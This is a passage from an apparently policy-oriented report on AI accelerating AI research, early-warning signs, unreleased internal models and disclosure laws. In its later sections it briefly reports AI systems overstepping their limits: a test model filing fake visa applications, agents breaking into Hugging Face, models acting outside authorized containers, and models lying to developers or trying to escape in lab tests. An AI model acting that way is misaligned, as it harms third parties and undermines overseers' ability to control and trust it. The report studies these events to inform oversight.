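Diminishing returns are already part of *r*. The other obstacles are not, and there is less evidence about them.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Millions of AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting if they had to share chips that a few thousand human researchers already find too scarce. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone might set off an explosion if small experiments are enough, but can't if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. As discussed earlier, carefully tuned small models predict a much larger model's prediction error well but its abilities poorly.

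Algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. One study mentioned earlier found that most past gains came from changes that help more at larger scale. If that continues, a company with a fixed number of chips could not fully exploit new gains. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. Researchers who expected no more chips might look for different improvements.

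The answer to this question also determines what outsiders can see. If the loop needs more compute, a developer will have to buy it, and the signs described in earlier sections will still work. Otherwise, outsiders who rely on those signs will miss the acceleration.

Data could also be a limit. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research is better placed than most fields to manage without new text, because a model can change some code, run it and learn from the result within hours, while a model learning biology may have to wait for an experiment with living cells.

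Some research tasks may be much harder to automate than others, though nobody has good data on which will remain hard. As in Davidson's model, the work left to people limits how much the whole process can speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic has since added an automated reviewer, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Theoretical work by Davidson and others suggests that the loop could overcome such bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough, but their model includes progress in hardware as well as software.

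Finally, some steps take time regardless of who does them. A large training run can last three months or more, so a developer can't train a new model from scratch every two weeks, as the ninth doubling in the *r* = 1.4 row seems to require. It could instead improve one model repeatedly through post-training, and more efficient methods would shorten training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

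### Is the loop strong enough already?

AI doesn't have to do all the research for progress to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies the strength of each link in the loop:

**Return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1**

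Ability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. One unit is a modest step, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

They use 1 for the return to research because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled. This is the same ratio as *r*, except that it counts compute as well as people. They use 6.5 for the last term, which is the slope relating the index to the logarithm of training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect. The middle term is almost unknown, so they calculate that it would have to be 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15%.

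Gaining one unit takes algorithms about 15% better, which takes about 15% more research effort. If a model one unit better raises research effort by more than that, it will speed up the search for the next unit. Anthropic would have met this condition if adopting Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive than it was with Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index rose 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point, below the threshold. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

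The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only human work, which is one part of research effort. So 9% is closer to an upper limit than a central guess for that period. But the 9% is an average, and the most recent steps probably added more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

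The threshold is uncertain too. It would fall to 13% if the return to research were 1.2 instead of 1, and to 8%, just below the estimated 9%, if the return were 1.9. A plausible change in one poorly measured number could therefore reverse the conclusion. But these returns come from Ho and Whitfill, who use a slightly different measure, so they don't show that the loop is already self-sustaining.

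### Ability at research and ability at everything else

A loop could accelerate without bringing TAI much closer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad ability, which produces economic value. The loop can continue even if only narrow ability improves. A model might become very good at making training code run faster but remain mediocre at running a clinic or negotiating a contract.

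This is plausible because AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparison between models and people is still informative. Open-ended work can't be checked automatically in this way.

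Acceleration could also come in spurts. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls only by about half, from 100 units to 50.5. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have little room to improve, since code that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

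Narrow progress might still turn into broad progress. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would help with almost any work. An observer who saw algorithms improving rapidly would therefore have trouble telling whether the spurt was about to end or was the start of transformative AI.

### Where the loop would show

A developer can see much more than outsiders can. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Several bear directly on the loop:

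- how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed test score;
- how the company divides its compute among training, experiments and running AI for its own research;
- how much of its research budget goes to compute instead of salaries;
- how many researchers it employs, and how they spend their time;
- which actions its AI systems may take without human approval.

The rest include experiments that compare AI with people and with mixed teams, staff surveys, and measures of whether people can still oversee the work. No single metric is reliable. For example, compute's share of the budget might rise because AI has replaced researchers or because chips have become more expensive. If that share rose while the number of researchers fell and algorithms improved faster, that would be much harder to explain without automation.

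Outsiders can estimate headcount and the division of compute from public sources, though only roughly. For most of the rest they depend on companies, which current rules largely do not require to report these figures. The public readings from 2026 come from the companies or from METR's visit to Anthropic:

| Sign | Reading | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Whether the code was valuable, and who chose to write it |
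| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Quality |
| Anthropic R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | How important the work was |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 4-fold in March 2026, 12-fold in October | The effect on the company as a whole |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding models | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | The share itself |
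| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 | Progress on open-ended work |

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. The true share may be higher, because the company can't trace every line. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But AI lets people produce a lot of code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive as they would be without it.

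Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the rise may still be informative. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if code were useless without a fixed amount of other work, and engineers had spent half their time on each, even instant coding could at most double the code they merged. The amount rose eightfold, so either the other work was not such a strict limit or much of the extra code had little value. The line count can't distinguish between these explanations, and Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about how to interpret it.

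The rise from 1% to 26% is more relevant because it concerns whole pieces of R&D work that AI completed largely on its own. Chan, Winter and colleagues take it from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 Anthropic report by Favaro and Peter Wright. If AI did 26% of research tasks, the range Davidson uses would imply a 1.35- to 2.5-fold increase in research output. This estimate would be misleading if the 26% were mostly routine work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The remaining 74% may therefore include most of the work that limits progress.

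Anthropic has tried to test judgment more directly. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was given the outcome, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's step was judged better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' steps were judged better only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview was therefore better at avoiding some human mistakes than at improving on good decisions.

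In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

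Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Controlled trials would be better, but they are becoming harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its trials had become unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others left out the tasks where AI helped most.

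### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of how much faster staff work would not show how much faster AI is improving, because progress also depends on compute and on steps that nobody can hurry. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough. If that guess is right, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would already have come close to doubling the pace of progress, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies a much smaller effect.

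METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty, and that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up AI research significantly, and an observer who tracked only the growth of training runs would have missed it.

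The result has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers also can't fully check the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

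Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, when AI could still do little research. The likely cause was the new emphasis on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether Mythos Preview was evidence of AI speeding up AI research, since an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump. Outsiders could see that models were improving quickly, but ruling out the compute explanation required access to Anthropic's internal data.

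### How fast the later stages might go

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, sets out four milestones for the later stages of AI development: a coder better than the best humans, an AI researcher better than the best humans, an AI researcher far better than any human, and superintelligence. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Much of this happens inside one company, which uses each new system to build the next.

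METR's findings led some people to expect events at least this fast. Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI research at Anthropic is speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. By a simple extrapolation, AI might be able to develop its own successors without human help in less than a year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

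Others expect the change later. Chan, Winter and colleagues extend METR's time-horizon trend and tentatively estimate that by mid-2028 AI could do research projects lasting several months. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, before the recent speed-up, METR asked experts and a group of people with strong forecasting records how likely effective compute was to be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%.

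If officials waited for full automation of AI research before acting, the 26 months they needed in the first section's example would be too long. In the calculation based on past values of *r*, progress is already ten times faster 17 months after full automation. To have a measure in place by then, officials would have to start at least nine months before full automation, when they would have only partial readings like those from 2026.

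## Who sees the signs: unreleased systems and reporting duties

The team that trains a new AI system usually knows about it first, followed by the rest of the company, then a few partners and government testers, and finally the public. The time this takes is part of the detection delay.

### From the training team to the public

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, early signs in training suggested it would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model for dangerous behavior before letting staff use it widely. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

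Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on April 7. By then many partners had been using it for several weeks, and the company was already discussing it with US officials. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access in June, a week before a similar model went on general sale:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
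| Probably March | Some partners start using it | A few weeks |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and its roughly 50 partners | 42 |
| June 2 | Anthropic offers access to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| June 9 | Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class | 105 |

Even on June 9, the public got a more restricted model than the partners did. According to Anthropic's system card for the June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 lacks them, and only a few trusted partners can use it. An outsider who tests the public version therefore underestimates what the model can do.

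Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos Preview's gain in exploiting flaws was real and about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Someone extrapolating from earlier public models would have expected this skill at exploiting flaws around November 2026. That seven-month error is about twice the 15 weeks between the model's first internal use and the release of Fable 5.

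The gap was longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI released about seven months after finishing its training. OpenAI disclosed one finding about GPT-6 Astra much faster, the day after staff reached it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that staff could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, which OpenAI defines to include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By September 1, Fortune (2026) reported, the US government and some organisations that protect critical infrastructure were testing the model with its full hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and announced its release.

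Companies do not release every system they build. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as an internal model that Anthropic uses heavily for coding and generating data but does not plan to release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

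Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic publishes occasional risk reports on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August 14 report covered the period up to July 15, so a model that staff began using on July 16 could have gone unmentioned until the next report. The previous report came out in February. If reports stay six months apart and each is a month out of date, a system could be in use for seven months before the public reads about it.

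A developer may be slow to learn how capable its own system is. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. A developer can also miss what its models do. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through a public State Department form in May 2026 and 19 more in August. The Polish outlet RMF24, in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that Anthropic detected the incidents only in late September, about four months after the first. A stricter reporting law would not have helped during those months, because Anthropic did not yet know about the incidents.

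### Proofs from models that nobody can buy

The clearest evidence that developers hold stronger systems than they sell comes from mathematics. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*). An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*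 describes the six papers, dated December 4.

Proofs are unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because outsiders can check them without access to the model. They are worse evidence of how far it is ahead of models already on sale, because a developer can let it work on one problem for days, and a released model might do as well with the same compute. OpenAI's mathematical results of early August came from a version of GPT-6 that went on sale about a month later, so some of the autumn's results may also come from models close to release.

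Outsiders also see only what a developer chooses to publish. The ability that matters most for the software feedback loop is improving training methods, and a model that excelled at it would produce trade secrets. A published mathematical proof is only indirect evidence of that ability.

### Whether the gap will grow

Security is one reason to hold a model back, but it has rarely kept a model from the public altogether. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz names only one earlier case, OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless.

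A developer may have a stronger reason to hold back its best model if the model speeds up its own research. Selling it would give rivals the same help and let them learn from its answers. Serving customers would also take up chips that could be used for research. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often let staff use versions with fewer restrictions, which may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. No company would offer all of that to the public, so some of the gap between internal and public systems would remain even if every model went on sale immediately.

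However, developers have a financial incentive to release systems quickly. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, so the ability that delayed Astra was also one it wanted to sell. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's warning and the release, but TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout still frustrated users and that Sam Altman apologized for it. A developer that waits also risks a rival releasing an equally good system first.

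Leaks and whistleblowers can also shorten the gap. Leaked data gave outsiders an idea of how OpenAI trained GPT-4. But Kwon and Casper caution that whistleblowing works only if an employee notices a problem, understands why a regulator would care and accepts the risk to their career. It is also better suited to exposing misconduct than to reporting that a model has become very good at research.

Developers will probably keep releasing the models they build for sale within weeks or months, but they may keep systems built for their own use, like Model 2, unreleased indefinitely. If the strongest systems are increasingly built for internal use, public releases will become a poorer guide to what exists.

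The same gap between internal use and release also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 129 days, it grows about 1.8-fold in the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and Fable 5's release. At twice that pace, it would grow about threefold.

### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws could make disclosure a duty instead of a choice. For warning purposes, the test is whether a rule would tell a government about a near-transformative system that a company uses only internally. The table compares three current laws with a US order from 2023 that is no longer in force:

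| Rule | Trigger | What the developer reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that it will |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
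| | A critical safety incident | What happened, and whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | Nearly the same, plus a registration every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months; 72 hours for incidents, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
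| US executive order of October 2023 | Training, or planning to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Training plans, security measures and results of safety tests | Commerce Department | On an ongoing basis |

The 2023 order came closest to passing the test. A developer had to report its large computing clusters and any powerful model it was training or planned to train, whether or not it meant to sell the model. Officials would have known that the model existed and how it did on safety tests, but not how much of the company's research the model was doing. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois's article on the order that replaced some of it.

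The EU could receive a notification before a model exists, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take when they plan it. For GPT-6, officials might have had notice eight months before release. But one more notification is very weak evidence of TAI, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because many models already exceed the threshold. GPT-4 did so in 2022, and GPT-6 probably exceeded it by a factor of 30 to 140. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included 33 models above the threshold, and Epoch could not confidently place another 22 below it.

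It is also unclear whether the EU rule covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer places "on the market". Kwon and Casper cite recital 97, which says a developer has done this if it builds its model into an AI system and puts that system into service. They think most models in serious internal use would qualify. But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts use them to interpret the law. An American developer could also argue that it uses the model only in the United States. Pistillo (2025) weighs the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

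Even if the Act applies, European officials would learn little about an internal system. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, developers must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a model kept internal, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents.

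California's law, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Officials could have learned about Mythos Preview through it, but perhaps not before the public did. If Anthropic's next summary was due at the end of March, the state would have learned of the model five weeks after internal use began and a week before the announcement. If the summary was due three months after internal use began, the state would have learned about seven weeks after the announcement.

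The summary's content is a bigger weakness. It covers the risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company whose AI did half its research could truthfully send a reassuring summary if it judged that risk to be low. Officials do not receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the company's account. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that word. The state may pass on what it learns to the federal government but is not required to.

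New York officials will at least know from the state's register which companies to watch. California has no such register, but its law protects employees who report dangers, which New York's does not, according to Kwon and Casper.

At the federal level, disclosure is mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. A classified test will determine which models qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Because the access period is tied to a release, the order does not cover an unreleased system like Model 2.

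Six companies made further voluntary commitments in September. Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord in which they promise audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations. After the visa applications came to light, the White House called incident reporting a national security duty, but UA.News found no mention of how it would check compliance or punish companies that didn't report.

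Companies sometimes tell officials first. OpenAI told the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In December, OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses their unreleased models had found in cryptography before announcing them.

Someone in government also has to understand what the companies report. The US center that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An Associated Press report carried in Spanish by América TeVé (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*) says the center hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its findings on some systems, so what its staff learn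 may not reach other officials or the public.

### How much more developers should disclose

Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current mandatory rules either do not adequately cover AI used for internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. The first criticism fits the EU rules best, and the second fits California's and New York's. A government could not rely on any of these laws to learn that a company's AI had begun to do most of the company's research.

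They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These reports would cover measures of automation like those described earlier, how companies decide to use internal systems more widely, and any incidents involving those systems. A stronger option would be to place auditors inside the companies, much as American regulators keep inspectors at nuclear plants.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal from a workshop of 20 experts, recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. Governments could also test internal models continuously and interview technical staff. These arrangements should be ready by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with little compute and little human help. The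 researchers estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a government that started preparing only then would be at least a year late.

Developers' best argument against wider disclosure is that details can help attackers and rivals. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity when it removed passages from its public report on Mythos Preview's risks. This argument is persuasive against publication but much weaker against confidential reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section* says that METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report, and some results of the company's internal monitoring for faster AI research. So Anthropic was willing to share such material with at least one outsider of its choosing.

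Confidential reports would still have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly written rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, because testing a model and using it for work are often the same activity. In a statement reproduced by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House argued that overseeing AI models would chill free speech and innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls might let a government slow down every company except one it favored.

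The Decoder reports that OpenAI has called for a national safety framework, independent audits, whistleblower protection and mandatory government testing of the most powerful models. But the testing would happen before release, so a developer could avoid it by not releasing a model.

Voluntary answers can also be incomplete. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply did not address the question.

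More frequent reports would reduce the delay even if they stayed confidential. Under a quarterly rule, if a system enters use at a random time, the next report comes a month and a half later on average, and three months later at worst. Monthly reports would cut this to two weeks on average and a month at worst. If AI research were advancing ten times as fast as today, as it might about a year and a half after full automation, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace, and one month would bring as much as ten months.

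## From warning to response: whether people act and how long it takes

A timely report on a powerful AI system is useless if the officials who read it do nothing. They may doubt it, or believe it but wait for someone else to act first. Even when they decide to act, a law can take years to have any effect. All of these delays reduce the time the warning provides.

### The argument that no sign will be clear enough

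Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who plan to act once artificial general intelligence is clearly near are waiting for a signal that will never come. His argument starts with an experiment published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real participants sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of eight groups. If each of the three had been as likely to react as a student alone, all three would have failed to react less than 2% of the time.

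Yudkowsky argues that people fail to react because everyone wants to look calm, so each person glances at the others and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

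The next step is that AI will never set off an equivalent alarm, for several reasons:

- Even inventors can fail to see their own breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.
- The date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading team knows, and most experts are not on that team.
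- Researchers judge the distance by how hard their work feels with today's tools. It will always feel hard, because nobody pays top researchers to do what has become easy.
- People can explain away each impressive result. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess took less general intelligence than they had thought.

If this is right, the signs will stay open to argument until the system itself exists, and people who feel too uncertain to act today will still feel that way. Yudkowsky adds that a society that ignores a danger thirty years away will probably also mishandle it when it is five years away, because its habits and incentives will be the same. On this view, people should start work now.

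The claim about ambiguous signs has held up well. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate the company's speed-up within a wide range. The claim that people need an alarm before they act is more doubtful.

### Dangers that people met without an alarm

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, tentatively accepts that fear of looking scared makes people less careful, but denies that fire alarms usually solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace thinks alarms work through a mixture of ordinary effects. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give anyone who is already uneasy an impersonal reason to get up. In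 a school or dormitory, an authority will also be angry with those who stay.

Grace then looks at other risks. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them in 1976, and several countries banned the chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people. It grew until scientists held a conference on it at Asilomar in California, though some of their colleagues objected to the end. People never agreed about covid or climate change, but a great many took precautions. Grace knows of no single event that made caution respectable in any of these cases. Evidence built up and a few people risked embarrassment, which made it easier for the next person to speak, so on this view the fear of looking foolish slows a response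 but does not prevent it.

The ozone response took eleven years, from the 1976 report to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Davidson expects AI to go from the 20% mark to full automation in less time, so a response that took as long would usually come too late.

Grace's most useful point for planning is that people design fire alarms in advance, deciding calmly how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone must then do. People can write a cautious rule for a distant emergency without looking frightened, and those who follow it later are only doing as they were told. This is an argument for fixed triggers, which Sarma and colleagues advise against because nobody can specify the right response in advance. Their objection is much weaker against a modest trigger, such as a rule that a certain test result obliges named officials to meet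 within a week and publish a decision.

### Whether a warning shot would be heeded

In this debate, a warning shot is an incident that exposes a danger without doing irreparable harm. Many people hope that one would persuade people who have not been convinced by forecasts and test scores. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against relying on this.

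A clear warning shot may never come, because the harm AI causes does not grow in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence. Smaller incidents soon stop being news. Around 2010, some people expected widespread concern if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models later did both in laboratory tests, and people mostly ignored it. A real disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers could argue that they must hurry to build better defensive AI.

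Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that shocks make governments act sensibly. Covid did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though researchers could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock mainly helps people who already have a plan, so those who want a good response to an AI disaster should plan it beforehand.

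### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

According to a New York Times report reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

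The public warning sign was also open to dispute. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Primarily a PR story’*, it drew little attention until OpenAI described its role on July 21. The article quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who regards OpenAI's account as publicity meant to show investors how powerful its models are.

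Yet people reacted quickly. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI by August 4, telling it to keep all its records of the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. At least 18 organisations signed a letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asking the Senate for safety standards set and enforced by the government.

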